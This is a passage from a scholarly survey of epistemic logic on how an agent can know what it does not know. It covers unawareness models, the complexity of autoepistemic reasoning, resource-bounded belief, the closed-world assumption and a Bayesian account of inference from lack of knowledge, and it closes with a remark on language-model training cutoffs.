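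Second-order ignorance therefore implies third-order ignorance, then fourth-order, and so on. For any p, there are only three possibilities: the agent is not ignorant, it is ignorant and knows it, or it is ignorant at every order.

The result is surprising because it seems easy for an agent to find out what it does not know by listing everything it knows, checking that the list is complete, and seeing what is missing. Fine replies that what is on the list may prevent the agent from knowing that the list is complete. This never happens in Levesque's logic, where an agent that only knows α always believes that α is all it knows. An agent with second-order ignorance cannot know, for any α, that α is all it knows.

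The proof depends on axiom 4. Fine shows that without it, an agent can consistently know that it is second-order ignorant, so anyone who accepts Williamson's argument has no reason to accept this proof. Axiom T matters less, because a similar result holds for consistent belief. With axiom 5, second-order ignorance cannot occur. *Don't We Know What We Don't Know?*, St Petersburg University's announcement of a talk by the logician Ahti-Veikko Pietarinen, gives another response, which is that people can justifiably assert that they are ignorant in this way even though they cannot know it. The theorem still holds on this view, but it is less of an obstacle in practice.

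### Possibilities the agent has never considered

Clara's case does not count against negative introspection for belief, because she is aware of what she believes. Economists have raised a problem that affects belief too. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes someone who signs a contract to build a house. It has not occurred to him that city regulations might forbid the driveway he has planned. He does not know that they forbid it, but it would be absurd to say that he knows he does not know. Nor does he believe that he has no belief about it.

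Economists call this unawareness. Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini defined it as not knowing p and not knowing that one does not know p:

Up = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp

This condition is too broad on its own, since Clara satisfies it and she has certainly thought about her car. Dekel and colleagues treat it only as a necessary condition. They have in mind a failure to foresee a possibility, as when a doctor decades before AIDS had no idea that such a disease could exist. A doctor who has heard of AIDS but cannot say what it is would know that she does not know.

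Economists call possible worlds "states", and in their models the set of states that an agent considers possible can differ from one state to another. Dekel and colleagues use an example about Sherlock Holmes's companion Watson. The dog barks if a person breaks in, the cat howls if a strange dog gets in, and the night is quiet if there is no intruder. Watson understands what barking and howling mean, but it does not occur to him that silence means anything, so on a quiet night he considers all three states possible.

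On that night Watson does not know that a person has broken in. He is also unaware that he doesn't know this, because he considers it possible that the dog barked and he does know. He would have known if a person had broken in, so noticing his ignorance would have let him conclude that nobody had, as in the older-brother argument. The failure of negative introspection keeps him from drawing this conclusion.

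This seems to be a good model of unawareness, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose we call Watson unaware of something if he does not know it, does not know that he does not know it, and so on without end. On the quiet night, he is then unaware of the human intruder but aware that he is unaware of the intruder, so he can identify a possibility that has supposedly escaped him.

### The impossibility theorem

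Dekel and colleagues proved that no model of this general type can do better. They impose three conditions on unawareness:

- **Plausibility:** Up → ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬Kp. An agent that is unaware of p does not know p, and does not know that it doesn't.
- **KU introspection:** ¬KUp. An agent never knows, of a specific thing, that it is unaware of it.
- **AU introspection:** Up → UUp. An agent that is unaware of p is unaware of being unaware of it.

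Suppose the agent also knows whatever is true in every state, a condition called necessitation. Then it is never unaware of anything:

1. If the agent is unaware of p, AU introspection gives UUp.
2. Plausibility, applied to Up, then gives ¬K¬KUp. The agent does not know that it does not know Up.
3. By KU introspection, KUp is false in every state, so ¬KUp is true in every state.
4. The agent therefore fails to know something that is true in every state, which contradicts necessitation.

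Dropping necessitation is not enough. If an agent that knows q also knows everything q implies, then an agent that is unaware of even one thing knows nothing, because every q implies whatever is true in every state. If we assume instead that an agent aware of q knows some obvious tautology about it, such as q → q, then an agent that is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

The difficulty arises because standard models assume that every sentence is true or false in every state, and that whether an agent knows a sentence depends only on the states in which it is true. "If it rains, it rains" and "I do not know that I am unaware of the regulations" are both true in every state, so an agent who knows one must know the other. The man with the driveway surely knows the first, but he has no view about the second.

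Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, reply that the theorem requires the three conditions to hold in every state. Some states don't describe situations the modeller cares about and are included only to represent what the agent fails to exclude. Step 2 of the proof gives an example, since the usual way to represent that an agent does not know ¬KUp is to include a state where KUp is true, and that state violates KU introspection. Fritz and Lederman give a standard model where, in the state of interest, the conditions hold and the agent is unaware of something.

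Fritz and Lederman also prove a new impossibility result that holds even for a single state. It assumes that an agent aware of ¬p is aware of p, and that an agent aware of p ∧ q is aware of both p and q. In a standard model, p is equivalent to p ∧ ⊤, so an agent aware of p is aware of the logical truth ⊤. It is then aware of the contradiction ¬⊤. But ¬⊤ is equivalent to ¬⊤ ∧ q for any q, so the agent is aware of everything. To avoid this, they distinguish attending to something, having the concepts for it, and being able to process it, and argue that two of these notions do not obey the rule about conjunctions. The rule seems hard to give up for having concepts, because it is difficult to see how someone could understand "the regulations forbid the driveway and it is raining" without understanding its first half. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, also keeps a single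 set of states, but revises necessitation instead.

### Two ways to model unawareness

Most other work gives up one of the two built-in assumptions. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern had already given up the second in 1988. Halpern and Rêgo compare that approach with later ones in *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*. In each world, the agent has a set of sentences called its awareness set. The agent implicitly knows p if Kp is true in the usual sense, and it explicitly knows p, written Xp, if p is also in its awareness set. The agent can therefore explicitly know one sentence without explicitly knowing another that is true in the same worlds.

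An awareness set can be any set of sentences. To represent missing concepts, one adds two restrictions: the agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every propositional letter in it, and it knows which sentences it is aware of.

*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper 2004) drops the first assumption. It gives each vocabulary its own space of states and arranges the spaces in a lattice, from the poorest vocabulary to the richest. A state in a poorer space describes states in richer spaces in less detail, and a sentence outside its vocabulary is neither true nor false there. When the actual state is in a rich space, the only states an agent considers possible may be in a poorer one.

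In their example, a buyer is considering buying a firm from its owner. The firm may soon benefit from an innovation (n), and it may face a lawsuit (l). The buyer has thought only of the innovation, and the owner only of the lawsuit. In fact, both n and l are true.

The actual state belongs to the space with both letters. The buyer considers two states possible, one where n is true and one where it is false, both from the space that has only n. The buyer therefore does not know n, and knows this. But l has no truth value in either state, so the buyer does not know l, does not know that they do not know it, and does not even know l ∨ ¬l. In this model, being aware of l is the same as knowing l ∨ ¬l. The owner is in the reverse position, aware of l but not of n.

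With awareness sets, the buyer instead considers all four combinations of truth values for n and l possible, but their awareness set contains only sentences about n. The buyer then knows implicitly, but not explicitly, that they do not know l.

The difference in awareness can also produce a sale. Without the innovation or the lawsuit, the firm is worth 100 talers. The buyer thinks it is worth at least 100 and the owner thinks it is worth at most 100, so both may be happy to trade at that price. In standard models, rational traders refuse a purely speculative trade because each infers from the other's willingness to trade that the other has unfavourable information. Here the buyer cannot infer from the owner's willingness to sell that there may be a lawsuit, since that possibility is not in the buyer's vocabulary.

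Halpern and Rêgo show that the two approaches essentially agree. With the two restrictions on awareness sets, the valid sentences are the same, as long as one counts a sentence in the lattice model as valid when it is never false, even if it is sometimes undefined. In both models, negative introspection holds wherever the agent is aware of the sentence in question. With A for "the agent is aware that", the axiom becomes

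(¬Xp ∧ Ap) → X¬Xp

### Knowing that one is missing something

An agent in these models can never explicitly know that it is unaware of p, because that thought contains p. But people often know that there is something they are unaware of. In an example from Halpern and Rêgo's *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, a family doctor refers a patient to an oncologist because the oncologist will be aware of relevant things that the family doctor is not. The family doctor cannot say what these things are.

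To express this, Halpern and Rêgo add quantifiers over sentences to Fagin and Halpern's logic. The order of the operators matters, as it did for the agent who knew that someone was a teacher but not who:

- X∃x¬Ax: the agent explicitly knows that there is something it is unaware of.
- ∃xX¬Ax: there is something of which the agent explicitly knows that it is unaware.

The doctor satisfies the first sentence but not the second. Fine's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes an agent that knows every logical truth, including truths about things it has never considered.

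In this first version, an agent could know that it was unaware of something, or know that it was not, but it could not be unsure. Every world had the same language, and the agent was aware of the same sentences in every world it considered possible, so it was either aware of everything in all of those worlds or unaware of something in all of them. Halpern and Rêgo (2009) solved this in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* by giving different worlds different languages. The doctor can now consider possible both a world whose language contains only what they are aware of and a world whose language contains more.

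### What the axioms are supposed to describe

Defenders of negative introspection can reply that Moore treats it as an axiom about belief, not about human knowledge. This fully answers the false-belief objection, since Clara does believe that her car is outside and makes no mistake about what she believes. It also greatly weakens Williamson's argument, which relies on the idea that knowledge needs a margin for error, because belief does not need one. Fine's result is not a problem either, because an agent that satisfies KD45 is never ignorant of its own lack of belief. But the man with the planned driveway is still a counterexample, because he has no belief about the regulations and does not believe that he lacks one.

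The other defence takes K to describe what is implicit in an agent's information, so that Kp means p is true in every state the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Negative introspection is then natural, because states that the agent cannot tell apart leave open the same possibilities. *An Epistemic Perspective on Agent Awareness* (Naumov and Pavlova, 2025) still adopts it as an axiom on this reading. The man's information does not settle what the regulations say, and this is implicit in his information whether or not he has thought about it. Clara is no counterexample either, because her belief about the car is not information in this sense. However, the reading does not help with Williamson's tree. The observer cannot tell 590 centimetres from 600, or 600 from 610, but can tell 590 from 610. Axioms 4 and 5 require indistinguishability to carry over from one pair of states to the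 next, and here it does not.

The implicit reading also has a drawback for autoepistemic logic, because it describes what follows from the agent's ignorance, whereas Moore's reasoner notices that ignorance and draws a conclusion from it. But the older-brother argument needs only the restricted axiom for explicit knowledge. Anyone who explicitly accepts "if I had an older brother, I would know it" must have considered having one, so unawareness cannot prevent them from noticing that they know of none.

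The scope of the theory has to change. On both Moore's account and Levesque's, whenever the agent does not believe a sentence in the language, it recognises that it does not believe it. For an agent with limited concepts, this is reasonable only if the language is restricted to those concepts. The lattice model already works this way, since it gives an agent full introspection within its own vocabulary. Even with this restriction, an agent may understand a sentence but lack the time or memory to work out whether its beliefs imply it.

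## The objection that a finite reasoner cannot survey its own ignorance

A reasoner can show that p follows from some premises by finding one proof, but to show that p does not follow, it has to rule out every possible proof, and there are infinitely many. Moore's ideal reasoner has done this for every sentence it does not believe. Moore offered that reasoner as a standard for real ones to approach as their time and memory grow, so it matters whether more time and memory would actually bring them closer to it.

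### The cost of finding an expansion

In propositional logic, the contrast between knowledge and ignorance is less sharp than the objection suggests. A single world in which the premises are true and p is false shows that p does not follow. Checking such a world is quick, but finding one can be hard. Thirty propositional letters give over a billion worlds, and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst cases.

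A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does p fail to follow from these objective premises?" is in NP because the evidence can be a world where the premises are true and p is false. The problem is harder when the premises contain K. The evidence for an expansion is a correct guess about which K-sentences are true, and checking that Kp is true requires showing that p holds in every world the guess allows, which may take another search. Problems in which checking one candidate can require a second search make up Σ₂ᵖ, a class on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which starts with NP and adds one nested search at each level.

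Deciding whether a set of premises has a stable expansion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means that the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. Thomas and Vollmer credit the proof of membership to Niemelä and the proof of hardness to Gottlob. Gottlob starts from questions of the form "Can I choose truth values for some letters so that ψ is true whatever values the other letters have?" For each letter x whose value one may choose, he includes the premise Kx ↔ x, which makes the agent believe either x or ¬x. The last premise, Kψ, requires the agent to believe ψ but gives no support for ψ, so ψ has to follow from the chosen values.

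For example, let x be the letter one may choose and y the other letter. The premises Kx ↔ x and K(x ∨ y) have an expansion, in which the agent believes x. If K(x ↔ y) replaces the second premise, there is no expansion, because neither value of x determines whether x and y agree.

Deciding whether p belongs to at least one expansion is equally hard. Deciding whether p belongs to all of them is complete for Π₂ᵖ, the class of problems that are in Σ₂ᵖ when their "yes" and "no" answers are swapped. These results carry over to only knowing, because Oα is true of an agent exactly when its beliefs form an expansion of α. Deciding whether α could be all that an agent knows is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding whether Oα → Kp is valid is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Levesque's operator lets an agent state the assumption "that is all I know" and reason from it, but this reasoning is no easier than reasoning in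 autoepistemic logic.

The problem can stay hard even when the premises are simple. Thomas and Vollmer report that it remains Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the only connectives in the premises are "and" and "or". The premises don't need negation to be this hard because Kp ∨ q is equivalent to ¬Kp → q, so a pair such as Kp ∨ q and p ∨ Kq still forces the agent to choose between two expansions. With "or" alone, the problem is NP-complete. It can be solved in polynomial time only if "and" is the sole connective or if all the connectives are of the "exclusive or" type.

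A reasoner can also save time by accepting an answer that may be incomplete. *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic* shows that the Kripke-Kleene construction, which stops when nothing more is forced, takes only polynomially many calls to a program that tests whether sentences are satisfiable. Such programs are often fast in practice. Whatever the construction settles is correct for every expansion. It settles everything when the premises are consistent and stratified, but otherwise it may leave some beliefs undecided. Someone who wants the expansions can run the construction first to reduce the number of guesses to try.

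### Proving ignorance in first-order logic

A program can list all the theorems of first-order logic by generating every possible proof in turn, but no program can list all the non-theorems. If one could, running the two programs side by side would eventually settle whether any given sentence was a theorem, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

This is a more serious problem for Moore's standard than slow computation. Suppose an agent has first-order premises without K, and assumes that it does not know p until it finds a proof of p. For each p, it will eventually reach the right answer and keep it. But if there is no proof, it will never be able to tell that it can stop looking. With more time, its beliefs get closer to the ideal reasoner's, but it never becomes certain, as the ideal reasoner is, about what it does not know.

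The agent also cannot generally prove from its premises that they fail to imply a given sentence. Inconsistent premises imply everything, so such a proof would also prove the premises consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The agent therefore needs some additional principle to establish its ignorance.

Perlis, in *Autocircumscription*, proposed a principle that works in many particular cases. He borrowed it from McCarthy's circumscription, a method of nonmonotonic reasoning that assumes a predicate applies to as few things as possible. Let A(P) be the agent's premises, where P stands for the predicates in them, and let q(P) be the sentence to test. The agent looks for other descriptions Z to put in place of P, and uses the rule

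A(Z) ∧ ¬q(Z) → ¬Kq(P)

If the new reading makes the premises true and q false, the premises do not imply q, so the agent does not know q.

McCarthy asked how an agent could decide that nothing it knows settles whether Ronald Reagan is standing or sitting. In Perlis's version, the agent knows that Bill is sitting, that Sue is not, that people sit exactly when they are not standing, and that Reagan is neither Bill nor Sue. If we read "is sitting" as "is Bill" and "is standing" as "is not Bill", all the premises are still true but "Reagan is sitting" is false, so the agent does not know that he is sitting. If we instead read "is sitting" as "is not Sue" and "is standing" as "is Sue", the premises are again true but "Reagan is standing" is false, so the agent does not know that he is standing either. The agent can therefore establish its ignorance from these two readings, without surveying all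 possible proofs.

The method also handles the older-brother argument. An agent accepts that if Carl were its brother, it would know. It interprets "is my brother" as true of no one and finds that its premises still hold. It concludes that it does not know Carl to be its brother, and therefore that he is not.

The method requires a suitable reading, and no procedure can find one for every non-theorem. Perlis hoped the method would cover most cases that matter in everyday reasoning. He proved that if the premises are consistent and do not contain K, adding the rule keeps them consistent, and every statement of ignorance the rule yields is true of the original premises.

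Completeness premises can lead the agent to contradict itself. Suppose it accepts that Carl or David is its brother, and that it would know if either one were. It correctly finds that its premises imply neither "Carl is my brother" nor "David is my brother", so it concludes that neither is, which contradicts its first premise. Perlis's consistency proof therefore allows only one completeness premise, about a single sentence. Under Moore's definition, the agent is ignorant of a sentence only if the sentence is missing from its final beliefs, not just from what the premises implied at the start. This avoids the contradiction and gives two expansions, one in which Carl is the brother and one in which David is.

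### Introspection takes time

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, reject the idea that a reasoner has a final set of beliefs. They complain that logicians study only the "final tray" into which conclusions eventually drop, and ignore when each one arrives. Their alternative, step logic, describes an agent that has finitely many beliefs at each step and uses them to form its beliefs at the next.

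A finite agent that reasons in steps cannot know at a given step what it does not know at that step. To find out that p is missing from its beliefs at step 5, it needs all its step-5 beliefs in place. Adding "I do not believe p" to them would change the set it had just inspected, and it would have to add infinitely many such reports, one for each missing sentence. Instead, at step 6 it forms the belief that it did not believe p at step 5, written ¬K(5, p).

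At each step the agent does the following:

- It reads the time from a clock and takes in any new observations.
- It applies modus ponens, inferring q from p and p → q, to the beliefs it had one step earlier.
- It records ¬K(i, p) for each p that it did not believe at the previous step i but that occurred inside one of its beliefs then.
- It notes any direct contradiction between two of its previous beliefs.
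- It carries its other beliefs forward, except for the old time and any pair of beliefs that it has already noted as contradictory.

The third rule keeps the number of reports finite, because the agent considers only sentences it has come across. The rule works like an awareness set, except that the agent's awareness grows as it reasons.

The older-brother premise now refers to the clock: "if it is now step x, and I did not believe b at step x − 1, then ¬b". Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis programmed the logic in Prolog and ran it on three versions of the problem. In each version, the agent also accepts s → b, where s could be "my parents have two sons" plus whatever else is needed to imply b. In one version, the agent has b from the start, so it never records that it lacks b and never infers ¬b. The table shows the other two runs, with the premises arriving at step 1.

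| Step | Without s | With s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | has the brother premise and s → b | has the brother premise, s → b and s |
| 2 | records ¬K(1, b) | records ¬K(1, b), and infers b from s |
| 3 | infers ¬b | infers ¬b, while still believing b |
| 4 | keeps ¬b | notes that b and ¬b conflict |
| 5 | keeps ¬b | drops both, but infers b again from s |

In the run with s, the agent has what it needs to infer b at step 1 but has not yet inferred it. When it does infer b, it therefore also records, truthfully, that it lacked b at step 1. One step later, it infers ¬b from this outdated record. At step 5 it can infer b again because it still believes s and s → b, but it cannot infer ¬b again because it had b at step 3. In Moore's logic these premises have one expansion, which contains b. Step logic reaches the same answer after a temporary contradiction, which does little harm because the agent draws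 only a few consequences at each step.

This depends on how one phrases the premise. If it reads "if it is now step x, then if I did not believe b at step x − 1, ¬b", the agent can apply the first "if" separately from the second. At step 3 it infers ¬K(1, b) → ¬b, which no longer mentions the present. It will always be true that the agent did not believe b at step 1, so the agent keeps inferring ¬b forever. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis had no general solution to this problem. It supports Moore's comparison of K with "now", because the argument is sound only if the agent's ignorance is current.

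Another weakness is that the agent treats one moment's ignorance as decisive. If b took four steps to derive instead of one, the agent would believe for part of that time that it had no brother, and it would have no contradiction from which to detect the mistake. If it had to act during that time, it would act on the false belief.

### Belief within a budget

An agent can instead search for an answer up to a set limit of effort, and report "I don't know" if it finds none. Rohit Parikh described such a procedure in 1987. Here "I don't know" means only that the search found no answer within the limit.

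Gerhard Lakemeyer and Hector Levesque, at first with Yongmei Liu, developed logics that sort beliefs into numbered levels by the effort needed to reach them. *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* (Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque, 2015) gives a propositional version. The agent stores each thing it learns as a separate piece of information. At level 0 it believes what it can read off these pieces after simple eliminations, such as reducing p ∨ q to q when it also has ¬p. It believes a sentence at level 1 if, for some letter p, it reaches that sentence at level 0 both by assuming p and by assuming ¬p. Each further level allows one more nested split into cases.

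Suppose you learn that the meeting is on Monday or Tuesday, that Ann is away if it is on Monday, and that Ann is away if it is on Tuesday. "Ann is away" is at level 1 rather than level 0, because no single piece of information implies it and you can't rule out either day. You have to assume that the meeting is on Monday, in which case Ann is away, and then that it is not, in which case it must be on Tuesday and Ann is still away. Even "p or not p" requires level 1 for an agent with no information about p.

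Klassen and colleagues prove that each level includes the one below, that every level contains only consequences of the agent's information, and that every consequence of finite information appears at some level. For a fixed level, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a sentence belongs to it, if each piece of information is a list of alternatives and each alternative is a conjunction of letters and negated letters. The agent can therefore establish with fairly little computation that it does not believe p at level 2, for example, even if finding out whether p follows would take more computation than it can do.

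This suggests a different reading of Moore's argument. Klassen and colleagues think that people who say they would know about an older brother usually mean that it would be obvious to them. The premise then becomes "if b, then I believe b at a low level", so the agent needs to search only that level. They consider this more flexible than step logic, where believing something means having already inferred it. They only sketch the idea because their own logic has no introspection. Lakemeyer and Levesque had published a logic of limited belief with introspection in 2013, though.

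The new premise is also stronger than Moore's. Whatever is obvious to the agent follows from what it believes, so "it would be obvious to me" implies "I would know", but not the other way round. The agent saves effort by assuming more, and the extra assumption is reasonable for brothers but much less so for errors in a long proof, which may follow from what the reader knows without being obvious.

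Levels of belief also cannot show that further thought would be useless, since a sentence missing at level 2 may appear at level 3. People can often see that no amount of thinking will settle a question, such as whether Reagan is standing. Klassen and colleagues would like to add a way of recognising such cases. Perlis's method of reinterpreting the premises is one way, because a suitable interpretation proves that the sentence does not follow at any level.

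### When an agent can name its own beliefs

So far K has mostly been an operator placed in front of a particular sentence. This makes it awkward to speak about beliefs in general, as in "some of my beliefs are false". Bolander (2003), in *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection*, gives the example of a robot that has to move a striped block it knows nothing about. The robot has to notice its ignorance before it can ask for help. With an operator, it has to list the things it does not know, such as whether the striped block is on the floor or on the white block. It would be simpler to say "for every sentence x about the striped block, I do not know x", but this requires names for sentences and a predicate K(x) that applies to the names. Perlis's K in autocircumscription is such a predicate.

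The robot's simple statement is also about the striped block. If the robot knows the statement, and what it knows is true, then the statement is one of the things it does not know. This is a contradiction, even though nobody intended a paradox.

The problem is general. A theory with names for its own sentences and a little arithmetic contains a sentence β for which it can prove

β ↔ ¬K(β)

In effect, β means "I do not believe this sentence". With an operator, the agent would get something like this only by accepting an odd premise such as ¬Kp → p, the relative of the liar that has no expansion. Here arithmetic supplies it, so the agent cannot decline it. Bolander proves that the axioms of KD45 are then inconsistent, if the agent also believes the theorems of arithmetic:

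1. Suppose the agent believes β. It also believes β → ¬K(β), so by axiom K it believes ¬K(β).
2. By axiom 4, it believes K(β) as well. Its beliefs are then contradictory, which axiom D forbids. So it does not believe β.
3. By axiom 5, it believes that it does not believe β. In other words, it believes ¬K(β).
4. It also believes ¬K(β) → β, so by axiom K it believes β. This contradicts step 2.

The argument requires the agent to be consistent and to know what it does and does not believe, but it does not require the agent's beliefs to be true. The same reasoning shows that no consistent set of sentences containing this equivalence can meet Stalnaker's conditions for stability. If β is in the set, then so are both K(β) and ¬K(β), which makes the set inconsistent. If β is not in the set, then ¬K(β) is, and the equivalence then puts β in the set, a contradiction. Perlis published a result to this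 effect in 1988.

Richard Montague and Richmond Thomason had earlier found combinations of plausible principles that are inconsistent for the same reason. The table gives Bolander's versions of them.

| Principle | Montague (1963) | Thomason (1980) | Bolander (2003) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent believes the theorems of arithmetic | yes | yes | yes |
| Axiom K | yes | yes | yes |
| Axiom T: what it believes is true | yes | no | no |
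| The agent believes each instance of axiom T | yes | yes | no |
| Axiom D | no | yes | yes |
| Axiom 4 | no | yes | yes |
| Axiom 5 | no | no | yes |

Montague's combination is a problem mainly for knowledge, while Thomason's affects belief. Thomason's too applies to Moore's reasoner, which believes every sentence of the form Kp → p.

Many researchers responded by going back to operators. Others gave up some of the principles or weakened the underlying logic. Bolander keeps both but limits the sentences to which the principles apply. Jim des Rivières and Levesque had shown in 1988 that there is no inconsistency if K applies only to the names of particular sentences and never to a variable. But this rules out the general statements that were the reason for using a predicate, and an operator could express everything that remains.

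To allow more, Bolander draws a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences it refers to. Since β refers to itself, a path from β can loop forever. He proves that the principles are consistent for a set of sentences if every path in its graph ends. He uses this to show that K can safely apply to a variable that ranges only over sentences of des Rivières and Levesque's kind.

The robot can then say "for every basic fact x about the striped block, I do not know x", where a basic fact is a simple objective sentence or its negation. The statement no longer covers itself, because it contains K. The sentences must also be simple, because the robot does know that the block is either on the floor or not on the floor.

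Bolander argues that keeping agents from reasoning about sentences like β loses nothing useful. That seems right for β itself, but his restriction also excludes some harmless-looking sentences. For example, an agent cannot apply the principles to "I have no contradictory beliefs", because that sentence covers all its beliefs, including beliefs about its beliefs. It can apply them to "I have no contradictory beliefs of the restricted kind", which Bolander thinks will be enough in many cases.

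## When not knowing something is evidence that it is false

Under Moore's expansions, the grounded alternatives to them and Levesque's only knowing, the agent can conclude that it has no older brother from the premise that if it had one, it would know (b → Kb). None of these formalisms determines whether the agent should accept that premise. Whether a completeness premise like this is true depends on how the agent gets its information.

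### Completeness by convention

Sometimes people make the premise true by agreeing on what to record. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of an airline database that lists every flight and the cities it connects. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse, one concludes that the flight does not fly that route. Leaving out the pairs of cities that a flight does not connect saves a great deal of space, because there are far more of them than pairs it does connect.

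Reiter's closed-world assumption is that ¬p holds for every basic positive fact p that the database does not imply. Suppose a school has four teachers, and its database lists two of them as teaching a certain student. No entry rules out the other two, so a query for teachers who do not teach the student returns nobody in ordinary logic, but returns those two under the closed-world assumption.

In effect, the closed-world assumption adds p → Kp for every basic fact p, where Kp means that the database implies p. Reiter stresses that this presumes total knowledge of the subject. If the school does not know whether a teacher has a particular student, a missing entry no longer means "no". The assumption also contradicts a database that contains only "a or b", just as Perlis's method led to a contradiction about Carl and David. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database of facts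 and simple "if … then" rules, where no statement leaves open which of several positive facts is true.

Brachman and Levesque's lecture slides *Defaults* (2005) describe a weaker version that leaves a and b open in such cases. They also point out a gap in the original version. If a flight guide lists no direct flight from my home town to any city it names, I can conclude that there are no direct flights at all only if the guide names every city.

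A missing entry can also stand for a positive fact. Denecker and colleagues imagine a customs database that records a passenger's nationality only if the passenger is not American. The completeness premise is then "if this passenger were not American, the database would contain their nationality", and a blank means "American". They consider such conventions true autoepistemic statements, unlike "most birds fly". But if an officer forgets to enter a foreign passenger's nationality, the premise is false for that passenger.

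Brachman and Levesque put the older brother example in a different category, "familiarity". No convention obliges anyone to tell Moore about his siblings. His premise relies on how families live and what people remember, and such premises are seldom certain.

### How much not knowing should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how strong the inference is when the premise is uncertain. Let d be the probability that the agent would know p if p were true, and assume that the agent never believes p when p is false. Then

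P(p | ¬Kp) = P(p)(1 − d) / [P(p)(1 − d) + 1 − P(p)]

Not knowing p multiplies the odds of p by 1 − d. The table shows the result for an improbable p and a probable one.

| Chance of knowing p if it were true (d) | Probability of p, starting from 10% | Probability of p, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 82% |
| 0 | 10% | 90% |

The logics discussed so far cover only the top row, where the agent accepts p → Kp outright. In the bottom row, the agent would not have heard about p even if it were true, so its ignorance is not evidence. In the rows between, the conclusion depends heavily on how probable p was at the start. Suppose an agent would have had a 95% chance of hearing about p if it were true, but has heard nothing. It can safely deny p if p started out improbable, but if p started out very likely, there is still almost one chance in three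 that it is true.

Not believing p is weaker evidence against p for an agent that sometimes believes p falsely. If the agent would believe p with probability d when p is true and f when p is false, not believing p multiplies the odds of p by (1 − d)/(1 − f). Suppose rumours of a merger reach an employee as often when no merger is planned as when one is. Then f equals d, and hearing no rumour gives the employee no evidence about whether a merger is planned.

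### Whether people adjust the inference

Psychologists described this reasoning a decade before Moore's paper. In *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge* (1975), Collins, Warnock and colleagues called it the lack-of-knowledge inference. They studied dialogues about geography and built the strategies they found into SCHOLAR, a tutoring program. Konolige cited Collins's work in *Circumscriptive Ignorance*, an early formal treatment of how to infer that an agent does not know something.

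Collins and colleagues contrast geography with a catalogue of moon rocks. If the catalogue contains no basalt, a program should answer "no" when asked whether the astronauts brought any back. But a program with no American volcanoes in its memory should probably answer "I don't know" when asked whether there are any. People do treat their knowledge of some parts of geography as complete. Most American adults know the states well enough to be sure that Moldavia is not one of them, even if they don't know whether it is a country.

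In one dialogue, someone was asked whether any part of South America other than Venezuela had oil, and answered "Not particularly". Collins and colleagues think this person knew facts about the other countries that were less important than oil, and so assumed they would have heard if those countries had any. The answer was wrong, since other countries also made money from oil, though less than Venezuela. The person would probably have known about another oil industry as large as Venezuela's, but not about a small one.

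SCHOLAR uses a similar rule to decide whether Guyana produces rubber. It answers "no" more confidently the more information it has stored about Guyana's crops, and the more important rubber is in Peru and Colombia, which do produce it. Both factors should raise d, so the rule at least changes SCHOLAR's confidence in the same direction as Bayes' rule would.

Gentner and Collins (1981), in *Studies of inference from lack of knowledge*, tested whether people reason this way. They gave 14 undergraduates ten scenarios and asked them to rate how likely events were, from −5 (certainly not) to +5 (certainly). In one scenario, the students rated how likely it was that someone who had seen an oriole and a starling had ever seen a robin. In another version, a niece remembered seeing an oriole and a starling but not a robin, and the students rated how likely it was that she had seen one and forgotten.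 The niece was either very knowledgeable about birds or a five-year-old who knew little about them. Some versions replaced the robin with a wren, which is less memorable.

| Mean rating | More memorable event | Less memorable event |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing said about the person's memory | 2.39 | 0.12 |
| Person does not remember the event | −0.97 | −0.59 |

Not remembering lowered the average rating from 1.26 to −0.78. Among people who did not remember, the average was −0.10 for novices and −1.46 for experts, so the students took expertise into account.

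The students also took memorability into account. If they had used the same d for robins and wrens, the robin would have remained more likely. Instead, the large lead for memorable events disappeared, and the small difference in the bottom row was not statistically significant. The students must have thought that failing to remember a robin was stronger evidence than failing to remember a wren.

These ratings concern other people's memories, because it is hard to manipulate what someone knows. But Gentner and Collins cite two memory experiments with similar results. People were more confident that a word had not been on a list if they thought the word was memorable, and more confident that an object had not been in a room if the object was striking.

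A second experiment, with 14 other students, tested whether people who are told nothing about a person's expertise judge it by how much that person can recall. Not remembering something lowered the ratings by 1.32 points when the person recalled two similar things, but by only 0.63 when they recalled five. If the students had taken greater recall as a sign of expertise, not remembering a robin should have counted for more in someone who remembered five other birds than in someone who remembered two. Gentner and Collins suspect that the longer list made students think more about how likely one more sighting was, and less about what the person knew.

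So people adjust the inference in the right direction when they know how expert someone is. It is unclear how they judge their own expertise, as Moore has to in the older-brother argument. The experiments were also small, and one cannot convert the ratings into probabilities to check whether people adjusted by the right amount.

### Events after a model's training data ends

A language model learns most of what it knows from text that ends at a certain date, its training cutoff. It has no chance of knowing about later events unless it searches the web or someone tells it about them. This case is the bottom row of the Bayesian table. The model may reasonably call a reported event surprising, but its own ignorance gives it no reason to deny that the event happened.

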